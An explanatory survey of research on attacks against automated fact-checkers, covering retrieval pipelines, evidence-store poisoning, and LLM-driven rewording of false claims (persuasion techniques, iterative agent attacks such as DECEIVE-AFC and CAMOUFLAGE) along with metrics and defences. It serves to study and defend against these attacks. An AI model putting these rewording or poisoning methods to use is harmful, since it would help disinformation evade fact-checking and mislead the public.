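# Machine-generated disinformation against automated fact-checkers: attacks and defences

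## How automated fact-checkers work and how attacks on them are measured

Automated fact-checkers are programs that judge claims against written evidence. A fact-checker takes a claim, such as "Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial", and searches a collection of documents for relevant passages. It then returns a verdict, usually *supported*, *refuted* or *not enough information*. Many systems also give a justification, which is a few sentences explaining the verdict.

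Researchers are interested in automated fact-checking because journalists cannot check the volume of claims online by hand. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, argue that Meta's decision to replace its professional fact-checking partnerships with notes written by users increases reliance on software. The public also uses such tools directly. For example, anyone on X can ask the accounts @Grok and @AskPerplexity about a post (He, Li and colleagues, 2025, *FACT2FICTION*).

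Anyone who wants a false story to pass, or a true one to look doubtful, therefore has a reason to attack the fact-checker. Language models have made the text for such attacks easy to produce. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* that a model can write a fabricated news article or a false explanation within seconds. The damage this text does depends on which part of the system it reaches.

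### One claim, from post to justification

The usual pipeline has four stages. In *claim detection*, the system picks out the statements in a post or speech that evidence could settle and that matter enough to check. It drops "Connery was the best Bond" as opinion and keeps the statement about the letter. Some claims need clarifying before the system searches for evidence. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) gives the example "we have 21 million unemployed", which nobody can check without knowing who "we" are.

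*Retrieval* comes next. A component called the retriever searches the evidence store (the documents, or the part of the web, that the system draws on) and returns a handful of passages. For the Connery claim, these might include blog posts that reproduce the letter and an article that traces it to Scoopertino, a website of invented Apple news. Another component, the verifier, reads the claim and the passages together and chooses the *verdict*. The claim looks true from the blog posts alone, but the article makes clear that it is false. Finally, the system writes its *justification*, here presumably that the letter began as satire.

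Organisers of research competitions divide the work into slightly more steps. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) lists a separate step for finding earlier fact-checks of the same claim, and asks participants to turn a finished verdict and its evidence into a full article with citations. Attack studies, by contrast, mostly give the system a ready-made claim, so they test the stages from retrieval onwards.

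### What a verdict states

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) set the three common labels in the dataset *FEVER*. They told annotators to mark a claim as supported or refuted when selected sentences from Wikipedia gave strong reason to believe it true or false, and as "not enough information" when no amount of Wikipedia text could settle it. Annotators had to ignore their own knowledge. Under the guidelines, the preferred label for "Shakira is Canadian" was "not enough information", even with the sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer" as evidence, because a person can hold two citizenships.

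A verdict is a judgement of what the documents in the fact-checker's store establish about a claim, which usually but not always matches what is true.

Other projects use different scales. Schlichtkrull and colleagues added a fourth label, *conflicting evidence/cherry-picking*, for claims that sources disagree on or that are technically true but mislead by omission. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact uses a six-step scale from "true" down to "pants on fire". A finer scale makes an attack easier because, as Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) observe in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, moving the verdict by one step is enough to produce an error.

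### How the retriever finds passages

Older retrievers match words. The method TF-IDF and its refinement BM25 score a passage by the words it shares with the claim and give rare words more weight, so that "Scoopertino" counts for more than "letter". Many current systems search by meaning, either instead or as well. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system computes the vectors of all stored passages in advance. When a claim *c* arrives, it computes one more vector and ranks each passage *s* by the cosine of the angle between the two:

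$$\text{sim}(c,s)=\frac{f(c)\cdot f(s)}{\lVert f(c)\rVert\,\lVert f(s)\rVert}$$

Here *f* is the embedding model. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and drops as the texts have less in common. The *k* highest-ranked passages go to the verifier. Qazi and colleagues tested their attack with values of *k* from three to ten. The systems that He and colleagues attacked retrieve five passages per search and use the straight-line distance between vectors instead of the cosine.

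The formula scores a passage by how similar its subject and wording are to the claim's, regardless of whether the passage is true. A fabricated report about Connery's letter can therefore match the claim more closely than any honest article. All attacks on the evidence store exploit this in some way.

Many systems combine word-based and embedding-based search. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) scores each passage 1/(60 + *r*) for its rank *r* in each list and adds the two scores. Neither kind of search is better on every collection. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), the best embedding-based system placed 73% of the relevant documents in its top five when searching biomedical abstracts, against 22% for the word-based method TF-IDF. On open-web evidence, scored by approximate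 text matches, TF-IDF led with 13% against 8%. A planted passage tuned to rank high in one system may therefore rank too low in another to be used.

### Classifiers, language models and agents

Three designs of fact-checker recur in the attack literature, and they fail differently.

The oldest design uses a *trained classifier* as the verifier. Researchers show a fairly small language network thousands of claims with their evidence and correct labels, and adjust it until it outputs the right label from a fixed list. Qazi and colleagues use one such network, DeBERTa. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that retrieves scientific abstracts by matching words, then uses one network to pick the relevant sentences and another to assign the label. Classifiers are fast and need little computing power, but they also learn shortcuts. On a set of climate claims from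 social media, Usmanova and colleagues got their highest accuracy, 62%, from a classifier that saw no evidence and guessed from the wording of the claim alone. Planted documents could not affect such a system, so robustness to poisoned evidence does not by itself show that a fact-checker works well.

In the next design, a general-purpose *language model with retrieved passages* replaces the classifier. The system puts the claim and the passages into the model's input and asks for a verdict and a justification. The model needs no special training and can weigh the passages against each other in writing. However, it can also mistake text inside a passage for an instruction, which a plain classifier cannot do.

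An *agentic fact-checker* lets the language model run the investigation. InFact, which won a 2024 competition, splits the claim into questions (who first published the letter?), writes search queries for each, answers them one by one and combines the answers. DEFAME, a 2025 system, uses the results of each search to plan the next. Attackers can also target the questions themselves.

*ClaimCheck* (2025) compares several fact-checkers on 500 real-world claims, without any attack. GPT-4o reached 53.2% accuracy with no evidence, while InFact, which uses the same model but can search a store of evidence, reached 72.4%. Those models are now old, but the gap gives an idea of how much evidence helps. More searching does not necessarily improve accuracy further. Pavlíček and colleagues ran 293 claims through one mid-sized model and found that adaptive and agentic search used two to nine times as many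 model calls as a single search, with no consistent gain in accuracy.

The same study traced the sources of ordinary errors. For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the retriever found the sentence that refutes it and the model's written reasoning concluded "refuted", but the model entered "supported" in the verdict field. An automatic consistency check found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". With small stores that held only relevant evidence, 34 claims that should have been marked supported or refuted ended as "not enough information", although the model had been given the complete evidence for 33 of them. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the full collections were used. Usmanova and colleagues, who call retrieval the main bottleneck, saw accuracy rise by 14 to 22 points when they replaced retrieved passages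 with hand-picked ones. The two findings are reasonably consistent if the size of the store determines which stage fails. Since these errors occur without any attack, a wrong verdict after an attack does not prove that the attack caused it.

### The datasets

Five collections of claims come up repeatedly.

- **FEVER** holds 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia, with the introductions of Wikipedia pages as evidence.
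- **SciFact**, from Wadden and colleagues, pairs 1,409 expert-written scientific claims with a store of 5,183 research abstracts.
- **AVeriTeC** contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, each with questions and answers sourced from the web, and comes with a store of roughly 1,000 web articles per claim.
- **LIAR-RAW**, which Yang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection*, assembled, has 12,590 PolitiFact claims on the six-step scale with unvetted web reports as evidence.
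- **RAWFC**, from the same team, does the same for 2,012 claims from the site Snopes with three labels: true, false and half-true.

FEVER and SciFact draw their evidence from edited sources. Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) tested early attacks on both in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*. The other three are closer to what a deployed system faces because their evidence comes from the open web, including unreliable pages.

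Journalists tend to investigate claims that look false, so 61% of the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set are refuted. A program that always answered "refuted" would therefore score 61% accuracy, above the 53.2% that GPT-4o scored without evidence. For this reason, many studies report macro-F1 alongside or instead of accuracy. For each label, *precision* is the share of claims given that label for which it is correct, *recall* is the share of claims that should have the label and receive it, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

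### Where an attacker can reach the system

An attacker can reword the *claim* so that the retriever misses the right passages or the verifier misreads them. An attacker can also poison the *evidence store* by adding fabricated documents or altering existing ones. Liu and colleagues catalogued 53 published attacks, of which 38 target claims and 13 target evidence. The other two construct new claim–evidence pairs that expose biases in training data, so they are more like tests than attacks on a running system. Fewer than a quarter of the 53 attacks had a matching defence.

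The *justification* is a third opening, which an attacker can exploit by reading it, without changing it. It names the evidence and reasoning that produced the verdict, and so indicates what a planted document would have to contradict. He et al. built their attack around this weakness, which is hard for fact-checkers to avoid because showing their reasons is much of what makes a fact-check worth trusting.

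Researchers disagree about which point of attack matters most in practice. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) argues that evidence attacks assume a control over sources that is hard to get when a system searches the live web, whereas anyone can submit a reworded claim. In effect, He and colleagues reply that attackers can add content to the web too, since AVeriTeC's stores draw on 397,491 sources, including platforms where any user can post. Qazi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by Carlini and colleagues that malicious content could enter widely used web collections and Wikipedia snapshots for under $60. Planting content is therefore affordable, but most experiments don't test whether a system would retrieve the planted page for the claim the attacker cares about, because they place the poisoned text directly in the store.

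### What a study assumes about the attacker

Two attacks with the same success rate can differ enormously in what they demand, so the assumptions deserve as much attention as the results.

*Access to the system.* In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit claims and read the results but cannot see the models or code. In a white-box, or full-access, attack, the attacker can inspect the models and compute which change of wording does the most harm. These terms describe only access to the models, so a black-box attacker may still be able to insert documents into the store held for each claim, as He and colleagues' attacker can.

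When attackers only add documents, the genuine evidence stays in the store and competes with theirs. When they alter or replace documents, the genuine evidence may be lost. Altering or replacing documents is a stronger attack, but it is harder to carry out, at least against sources the attacker does not own. Replacement also makes results harder to score. If the only passage that refutes a claim is gone, "not enough information" is the correct verdict on the remaining evidence, yet most studies would count it as an error.

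The *poison rate* is the share of evidence that is poisoned, and its meaning depends on which evidence is counted. Qazi et al. count the whole evidence store. They added five fabricated sentences for every training claim, which gave rates of 3.1% for RAWFC and 7.4% for LIAR-RAW. An attacker targeting a single claim would need five sentences among RAWFC's 248,000, or about 0.002%. He et al. calculate the rate per claim. Their stores hold an average of 823 documents for each claim, so a rate of 1% is about eight documents and 8% is about 66. *GPE* (2026) also mixes true and poisoned documents separately for each claim, at several set ratios, and leaves the claim and its correct label unchanged.

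The *share of retrieved passages that are poisoned* measures how much of what the verifier reads is poisoned. It is usually far higher than the poison rate because attackers write their text to rank well. In Qazi and colleagues' tests, poisoned text made up 7.4% of the LIAR-RAW store but up to 35% of the retrieved passages. He and colleagues' simplest system searches once, using the claim itself as the query. When they tested it against an older attack called PoisonedRAG, poisoned text made up 1% of a claim's documents but 69% of the passages retrieved.

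Most attacks poison the evidence that a finished system consults. Qazi and colleagues poisoned only the evidence used to train their classifier and left the evidence for the test claims clean. Their performance losses therefore measure how badly the classifier learned, and are not directly comparable with losses from attacks that mislead a system after training.

When a study tests a protective filter, the result depends partly on whether the attacker knows about the filter. An adaptive attacker does, and designs text to get past it, so a test that uses only attackers unaware of the filter is a weak one. Qazi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the type of retriever and classifier but nothing about the filter, and they acknowledge that this setting is easier for the defender.

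### The measures, with a worked example

The simplest measure compares a fact-checker's accuracy before and after an attack. *Absolute accuracy loss* is the difference in percentage points. *Relative accuracy loss* is that difference divided by the original accuracy. The same two calculations apply to F1.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked claims whose verdict changes to the one the attacker wants, typically "supported" for a false claim or "refuted" for a true one. The *system failure rate* is the share that end with any wrong verdict, including "not enough information". He and colleagues compute both rates only over claims whose true label is supported or refuted and which the system judged correctly before the attack. This left 265 to 274 of AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, depending on the system.

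In a hypothetical example, a fact-checker judges 100 claims and gets 80 right, each with a verdict of "supported" or "refuted". After an attack, 30 of those 80 verdicts change to the opposite and 10 change to "not enough information". The other 20 verdicts are still wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | 30 / 80 | 37.5% |
| System failure rate | (30 + 10) / 80 | 50% |
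| Absolute accuracy loss | 80% − 40% | 40 points |
| Relative accuracy loss | 40 / 80 | 50% |

A study could accurately report any of these numbers as its main result for the same attack. If it divided by all 100 claims, it would report a success rate of 30%. The failure rate and the relative loss are equal here only because the 20 wrong verdicts stayed wrong. If the attack had corrected five of them, accuracy would have fallen by 35 points instead of 40, but the failure rate would still have been 50%.

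Relative losses look most dramatic where the system was weak to begin with. The largest loss in Qazi and colleagues' study, 46.9%, is a fall in F1 on LIAR-RAW from 0.280 to 0.148, or 13 points. Their worst result on RAWFC is a relative loss of 15.2% from a starting value of 0.519, which comes to about 8 points. In relative terms LIAR-RAW suffered three times as much, in points less than twice as much. (Both figures come from single training runs.)

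The failure rate also includes random variation, which should be subtracted. Pavlíček and colleagues found that sending the same request twice can produce different verdicts. If four of the 80 correct verdicts in the invented case would have changed on a second run anyway, the attack did not cause five percentage points of the 50% failure rate. A control run without poison would show how many verdicts change without an attack.

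### Why an altered claim needs a correct label

Attacks that reword a claim can change its meaning, and with it the correct label, a problem that attacks on evidence mostly avoid. For example, the claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" is false, because D'Antoni produced the film and Peter Yates directed it. If an attacker rewrites it as "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt", the claim is still false, and a system that now answers "supported" has made a mistake. But if an automatic paraphraser changes "directed" to "produced", the claim becomes true and "supported" is the right answer. An experimenter who kept the old label would wrongly count this as a successful attack.

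The altered claim must therefore keep its true label, or, where the change reverses the meaning on purpose, the experimenter must reverse the label too. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, built this requirement into two scores. They count an altered claim as correct if it is grammatical, carries the right label and meets the rules of the task. For each attack *a* they had people inspect a sample of about 100 claims to estimate the correctness rate *c*ₐ. The *potency* of the attack is then

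$$\text{Potency}(a)=c_a\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\bigl(1-f(\hat{Y}_{s,a},Y_a)\bigr)$$

where *S* is the set of systems under attack and *f* is the score, between 0 and 1, that a system *s* earns when its answers *Ŷ* meet the true labels *Y*. In words: average how far the systems fall short of a perfect score, and multiply by the share of altered claims that are valid.

Correcting for the share of valid claims can reverse the ranking of attacks. In tests on six systems, Thorne and colleagues compared hand-written rules for rephrasing claims with an automatic paraphraser. Before the correction, the paraphraser looked slightly stronger, with an average shortfall of 65.6% against 63.2% for the rules. But only 34% of its claims were valid, compared with 89.5% for the rules, so its potency was 22.3% and that of the rules was 56.5%. Ordinary, unaltered claims scored 43.5%, higher than the paraphraser.

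Potency counts every error, including those the systems would have made anyway, so in the last comparison the damage due to the rules is closer to the 13 points by which they exceed the unaltered claims. Multiplying by *c*ₐ is also a rough correction, because it treats errors as equally common on valid and invalid claims. A good system will seem to err more often on claims with the wrong label, so potency probably still somewhat overstates the strength of attacks that produce many invalid claims.

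The counterpart for defenders is *resilience*, a system's average score over all attacks *A*, with more weight for attacks that produce more valid claims:

$$\text{Resilience}(s)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}c_a\, f(\hat{Y}_{s,a},Y_a)}{\sum_{a\in A}c_a}$$

Of the five attacks in the study, the hand-written rules carry 31% of the weight and the paraphraser 12%. The systems date from 2018 and are now of historical interest. The system that had scored best of the six on the original task reached a resilience of 51.1%, while one that had ranked below it reached 58.7%. Part of the lower-ranked system's advantage came from mostly answering "not enough information" when the rules had altered a claim, because the scoring gives credit for that label without requiring evidence. Under the system failure rate, that answer counts as a failure whenever the true verdict is supported or refuted.

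## Claims reworded to escape a correct verdict

The easiest way to attack an automated fact-checker is to reword the claim and leave the evidence unchanged. A language model can generate as many versions as the attacker wants to try. The attack works only if people still understand the new sentence as the same false claim but the fact-checker gives it the wrong verdict.

Rewording a claim can prevent a fact-checker from retrieving the right evidence. Retrievers rely heavily on names, and Liu and colleagues describe an attack that removes names from the claim, so that "Harvard University" becomes "university". The retriever then returns pages about universities in general, and the verifier doesn't receive the page that would refute a false claim about Harvard.

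Rewording a claim can also make a verifier reach the wrong verdict when it has the right evidence. FEVER includes the false claim that The Hunger Games is a series of three films, when Wikipedia lists four. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeat "The Hunger Games" several times at the start of the claim. A verifier that had rejected the original claim accepted the new version, even though it was given the same Wikipedia sentence.

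### Early attacks, 2019 to 2021

The FEVER 2.0 contest set teams of attackers against eight fact-checking systems. According to Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, the attackers could try out 50 claims at a time, twice a day, before submitting up to 1,000. Some attacks needed only arithmetic. One team changed dates, for instance from "in 2001" to "4 years before 2005", and the systems gave the right label to 34% of such claims on average. Another team rewrote Wikipedia sentences in vocabulary borrowed from other texts. The systems labelled 43% of these correctly but never found the right evidence, so the correct labels look like luck. (There were only nine such claims.)

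Niewinski and colleagues also gave a modified GPT-2, an early language model, text from two linked Wikipedia pages and had it write new claims that drew on both. With invalid claims discounted, their entry reached a potency of 67%, compared with 50% for the organisers' hand-written rules.

In 2020 Atanasova and colleagues automated the search for *trigger words*, short strings that push a verifier towards a chosen verdict when added to a claim. Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FACTEVAL*, explain that an algorithm uses the verifier's internal calculations to adjust the candidate words and make the wrong verdict as likely as possible. This requires full access to the model. Atanasova and colleagues then used GPT-2 to write fluent claims around the triggers. Kim and colleagues (2021) changed only the register, using a language model trained on chat to rewrite FEVER claims as casual conversation.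 One retriever's recall fell from 90% to 72.2%.

These systems are long obsolete, though their trouble with missing names and extra reasoning steps turns up again in the studies from 2026.

### Typos and other small edits

Mamta and Cocarascu asked whether language models had overcome the brittleness of the older classifiers. Their benchmark, FactEval, applies 16 kinds of small edit to FEVER claims and leaves the evidence unchanged. Some edits imitate careless typing, such as swapped letters or a repeated word. Others write numbers out in words, substitute look-alike characters such as ñ for n, or add a tautology to the end. Mamta and Cocarascu tested Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, all open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the older classifier BERT.

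All four models remained vulnerable. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, typos, tautologies and phonetic misspellings did the most damage, and Llama 3 was the easiest model to fool. Gemma held up best when it answered directly, while Mistral did better when it had to reason step by step first.

Systems that search the web seem less vulnerable to such edits. In the *DECEIVE-AFC* experiments, four of FactEval's edits succeeded against 4% to 12% of claims on three such systems. Replacing letters with digits, which would also make the claims hard for people to read, made one of the systems refuse to answer so often that the study reports no success rate for it.

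Even small edits can change what a claim means. Mamta and Cocarascu's own example of a synonym swap turns *A Good Day to Die Hard* into "A nice Day to Die Hard", which is not the film's title. A verifier that does not label the new claim as supported is arguably correct.

### Persuasive rewording

Leite and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, rewrite each test claim once with each of 23 persuasion techniques used in propaganda, taken from a published catalogue. After checking whether the claims' labels still held, they dropped eight techniques. The other 15 fall into five groups: manipulative wording, calls (slogans and phrases that shut down discussion), justification (appeals to authority, popularity, values or group pride), attacks on reputation, and distraction. The test claims were 6,666 from FEVER and 7,389 from FEVEROUS, a later dataset with longer claims and with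 evidence from Wikipedia's tables and lists as well as its sentences.

The study tests the verdict and the retrieval separately. To test the verdict, it gives the verifier the passages that annotators marked as the correct evidence, so errors cannot come from a failed search. The verifier must answer true or false. A *blind* attacker picks a technique at random. An *oracle* attacker tries every version of the claim and keeps the one that makes the verifier most confident in the wrong answer, which requires access to the verifier's confidence scores.

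The main verifier was RoBERTa, a trained classifier from 2019. Its accuracy on FEVER fell from 94.3% to 76.4% under the blind attacker and to 16.4% under the oracle. On FEVEROUS it fell from 89.4% to 72.6% and 25.0%, respectively. Fine-tuned Llama 3 and Mistral had comparable losses, as did a Llama 3 not trained on these datasets. Neutral paraphrasing by the same Qwen model lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVER by only three points, so rewriting alone did not cause the losses.

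These averages combine two kinds of error that occurred at very different rates. Among claims that RoBERTa had originally judged correctly, the blind attacker got 7.0% of the false ones accepted as true on FEVER and 3.9% on FEVEROUS, but got 39.2% and 44.9% of the true ones rejected. Persuasive rewording is therefore more useful for discrediting accurate reporting than for spreading lies. Some of those rejections may not be mistakes. When a reworded true claim adds that everyone is celebrating the fact, it includes an assertion that Wikipedia does not support, and neither of the verifier's two labels fits it well.

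The oracle, which had fifteen tries at each claim, got 75.9% of false claims accepted on FEVER and 43.4% on FEVEROUS. If the techniques succeeded independently of each other at their measured rates, at least one would work for about 74% of false claims on FEVER and 57% on FEVEROUS. The oracle's advantage therefore seems to come from making repeated attempts and seeing the scores. A fact-checker that hides its confidence and limits repeated queries would remove much of that advantage.

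Five techniques got at least 5% of false claims past the verifier on both datasets, even with the correct evidence supplied. The table shows those rates and the harm to retrieval on FEVER, measured as the fall in the share of correct pages among the top five results. The retrievers are BM25, which matches words, and Contriever, an embedding model.

| Technique | False claims accepted, FEVER | False claims accepted, FEVEROUS | Recall lost, BM25 | Recall lost, Contriever |
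| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obfuscation (vague wording) | 38% | 15% | 53 points | 42 points |
| Repetition | 25% | 10% | 9 points | 2 points |
| Slogan | 7% | 18% | 29 points | 23 points |
| Flag waving | 10% | 6% | 16 points | 6 points |
| Appeal to popularity | 5% | 6% | 9 points | 1 point |

Obfuscation did the most harm overall and hurt both the retriever and the verifier. It replaces a checkable detail with a vaguer one, such as "Thanksgiving" with "holiday season", which removes a search term and makes the contradiction with the evidence less clear. Repetition keeps the claim's original words, so the retriever performs almost as before, but the verifier accepts a quarter of the false claims on FEVER. Attacks on reputation and distraction stayed below 5% on both datasets once the verifier had evidence.

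Across all 15 techniques, blind rewording lowered BM25's recall by 17 points on FEVER and 16 on FEVEROUS. Contriever's recall fell by 8 and 12 points. The study did not run retrieval and verification together, so the retrieval losses can't simply be added to the verdict losses. A working system that finds no relevant page can also answer "not enough information", which these verifiers could not do.

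### Letting an agent search for the wording

The attack in *DECEIVE-AFC* targets fact-checkers that search the live web. It keeps rewording a claim until the fact-checker no longer reaches the correct verdict, whereas Leite and colleagues used techniques chosen in advance.

An attacker can reword a claim using three families of strategy. The first tries to make evidence harder to find by using rare synonyms, descriptions in place of names, or background detail that scatters the keywords. The second makes the claim harder to reason about by adding nested clauses, double negatives, conditional phrasing, or true but irrelevant statements. The third adds steps to the checking of a simple fact. For example, a claim might identify a person only by their connection to someone else, so the fact-checker has to identify both people before checking the claim, and an error at any step makes the check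 fail.

GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, writes a candidate claim. A version of GPT-4o with web search serves as a practice target and returns a verdict and a justification. An evaluator compares these with the verdict and justification for the original claim, and a component called the semantic guard checks whether the meaning has changed. A planner then decides whether to stop, refine the wording or switch strategy, for at most ten rounds. Only the finished claims go to the real targets, so the attacker doesn't need access to their models or a long series of suspicious queries.

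The test set contained 1,642 real-world claims, split almost evenly between true and false. The three real targets were DEFAME, HiSS and LEMMA. DEFAME is the agentic system that uses the results of each search to plan the next. HiSS breaks a claim into smaller ones and verifies each through questions. LEMMA writes several search queries and reasons over the results.

| System | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate | Best FactEval edit |
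| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice target | 90.5% | 57.4% | 36.6% | not tested |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% | 8.9% |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% | 12.1% |

The rewrites transfer well to DEFAME, which was not used in the search for wordings. Its accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Because the test set contains only true and false claims, the success rate combines false claims judged true with true claims judged false. The study's precision and recall for the practice target allow a rough separation of the two, if "positive" means true. The share of true claims that target got wrong rose from about 15% to 60%, and the share of false claims it accepted rose from about 4% to 25%. As in Leite and colleagues' results, the error rate was higher for true claims, but accepting a quarter of false claims is still a serious failure.

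The practice target started with high accuracy partly because its search often found a published fact-check of the same claim, including the verdict. Rewording may therefore work partly by keeping the search from finding that fact-check. This would still be a weakness, but in search rather than reasoning, and the experiments don't separate the two.

*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) queries the real system directly, without a practice target, at most ten times per claim. The attacker sees only the system's true-or-false verdict. After each failure, one GPT-4o agent revises the instructions for another, which writes the next version of the claim. On 500 political claims from PolitiFact, the attack succeeded against 20% of those that Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, had originally judged correctly. The rates for two research systems were 30% and 40%.

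The rate was 97% against ClaimBuster, one of the oldest automated fact-checkers. Bethany and colleagues count "not enough information" as a wrong answer in that test, and ClaimBuster often gave it, so this number is closer to a system failure rate.

### Whether it is still the same claim

All these success rates depend on the reworded claim still making the same statement. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where it doesn't, starting from the false FEVER claim "Danger UXB is a desk". *Danger UXB* is a British television series. When asked to rewrite the claim with a constraint weakened or left out, GPT-4.1 produced "Danger UXB is a television series". The verifier's verdict was no longer "refuted", so the attack counted as a success by the usual measure, even though the rewrite had corrected the error.

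To measure how common this is, Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and the smaller Mistral-7B rewrite 400 refuted FEVER claims in five styles. A trained model split each original into elementary facts, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any qualifiers that affect its truth, such as a date or a "not". A rewrite counts as valid only if every one of those facts still follows from it. The valid success rate is then

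$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[v(c'_i)\neq\text{refuted}\right]\cdot H(c_i,c'_i)$$

where *N* is the number of claims that the verifier originally refuted, *v*(*c*′) is its verdict on the rewrite, and *H* is 1 if the rewrite *c*′ preserves the original claim *c* and 0 if it doesn't.

Counting only valid successes sometimes lowers the success rate sharply. When Mistral removed or weakened details in claims, a verifier based on the language model Gemma changed its verdict from "refuted" for 78.4% of them, but only one of the 375 claims (0.27%) was a valid success. Across all the styles and both rewriters, the valid success rate against Gemma never exceeded 8.8%.

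Some attacks, however, still succeed after the correction. When GPT-4.1 rewrote claims in more complex sentences, it fooled a BERT verifier on 57.1% of them before the correction and 51.7% after it. Mistral's rate in the same style fell from 90.0% to 15.1%. A more capable rewriter may be more dangerous even if it fools the verifier less often, because it keeps the false claim intact. The rewriters also had only one attempt per claim and no feedback, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often.

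Cen and colleagues' check also makes mistakes. It agreed with human judges on 87.5% of 400 pairs, but the judges found about one in five of the rewrites it passed to be invalid, so the corrected rates are, if anything, still somewhat high. The most convincing evidence comes from a small repair experiment. GPT-4.1 restored the missing meaning in 40 invalid rewrites that had fooled the verifier, making as few changes as possible. All 40 then passed the check, but only nine still fooled the verifier.

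None of the other studies applies a test this strict. Leite and colleagues took 690 rewrites, 30 for each of their initial 23 techniques, and had a trained annotator judge them against the correct evidence without seeing the original claims. For the 15 techniques they kept, the annotator's verdict matched the original label in 90% of cases. Most of the rest had become impossible to verify, and under 2% had switched between true and false. This is decent evidence that the labels are mostly right, but it doesn't show that the rewrites make the same claims as the originals, because a false claim can turn into a different false claim and keep its label.

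In the paper's example, a false claim states that the Malaysian plover's eggs take 50 days to hatch. The obfuscated version refers only to "the species" and "approximately one and a half months". An annotator with the plover article can still see that the number is wrong, but a retriever has only the sentence, and no search engine or human researcher could tell from it which species to look up. Obfuscation lowers BM25's recall by 53 points, and some of that drop must come from claims that have lost their subject in this way. The results for repetition are more persuasive, since the false statement usually stays word for word and 29 of the 30 sampled rewrites kept their label.

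The oracle results are also less certain because the annotator checked random rewrites, while the oracle picks the most misleading of fifteen. If one rewrite in ten is invalid, at random, about four claims in five will have at least one invalid version among their fifteen. An attacker who selects for wrong verdicts will tend to pick those versions. The rewrites chosen by the oracle therefore need their own check on meaning before the near-total collapse can be accepted.

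*DECEIVE-AFC* checks during the attack that each rewrite keeps the original claim's meaning. In the search, a rewrite must score at least 0.85 on embedding similarity to the original, and a second model must find that the two sentences imply each other. The final evaluation requires only a similarity of 0.7 and no outright contradiction, and people review the borderline cases. Without this check during the search, the attack flipped 43.3% of verdicts, but its rate of valid successes was only 23.1%.

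Whether it removes enough is less clear. Cen and colleagues tried a similarity filter with the same embedding model and a threshold of 0.65. Before filtering, GPT-4.1's attacks by omission succeeded against Gemma on 41.1% of claims. The filter reduced this only to 40.3%, although only 2.1% were valid. Ruling out contradictions doesn't catch omissions either, since "Danger UXB is a piece of furniture" is compatible with its being a desk. Much therefore depends on the human reviewers, and the paper gives neither their number nor how often they agreed.

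Bethany and colleagues used human judgements more carefully. Three annotators judged 200 pairs of claims, with fairly good agreement on meaning (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers then set their automatic thresholds so that no rewrite the annotators had rejected would pass, but they chose and assessed the thresholds on the same 200 pairs. The attack also gets up to ten attempts to find a sentence that passes the check and fools the fact-checker, which favours rewrites whose changes in meaning the check misses. The successful rewrites use "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more than the originals do. A claim that something reportedly happened is weaker than a claim that it happened, and a fact-checker could reasonably treat it differently.

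There is a case for a looser standard, because someone spreading a rumour doesn't care whether the new sentence implies the old one, as long as readers come away believing the same false thing. Vague or hedged wording may do that very well, and a strict test such as Cen and colleagues' would discard some rewrites that work in practice. Settling this would take an experiment in which people read both versions and report what they believe. None of these studies included one, so they are better evidence of how software responds to changed wording than of how much misinformation would get through.

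### What defenders can do

The successful rewrites in Bethany and colleagues' experiments were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and much harder to read. That suggested a defence in which GPT-4o puts each claim into plain language before it reaches the fact-checker. With this defence, the attack success rate fell from 20% to 10% against Perplexity and from 30% to 11% against one research system, but ClaimBuster still failed on 58% of claims.

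Since the simplifier was told to remove ambiguous qualifiers, some of the improvement may come from turning hedged claims back into the blunt originals. That is probably welcome to a platform trying to catch rumours, but it could be unfair to a writer who hedged for good reason. The test also covered only rewrites that had already escaped a correct verdict, so it doesn't show how many ordinary claims the simplifier would spoil.

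*DECEIVE-AFC* proposes two other measures but tests neither. Developers could train the verifier on pairs of original and reworded claims. They could also add checks between the stages to detect when search queries have drifted from the claim or the sources are poor. The second idea fits the evidence on obfuscation, where much of the harm occurs before the verifier runs.

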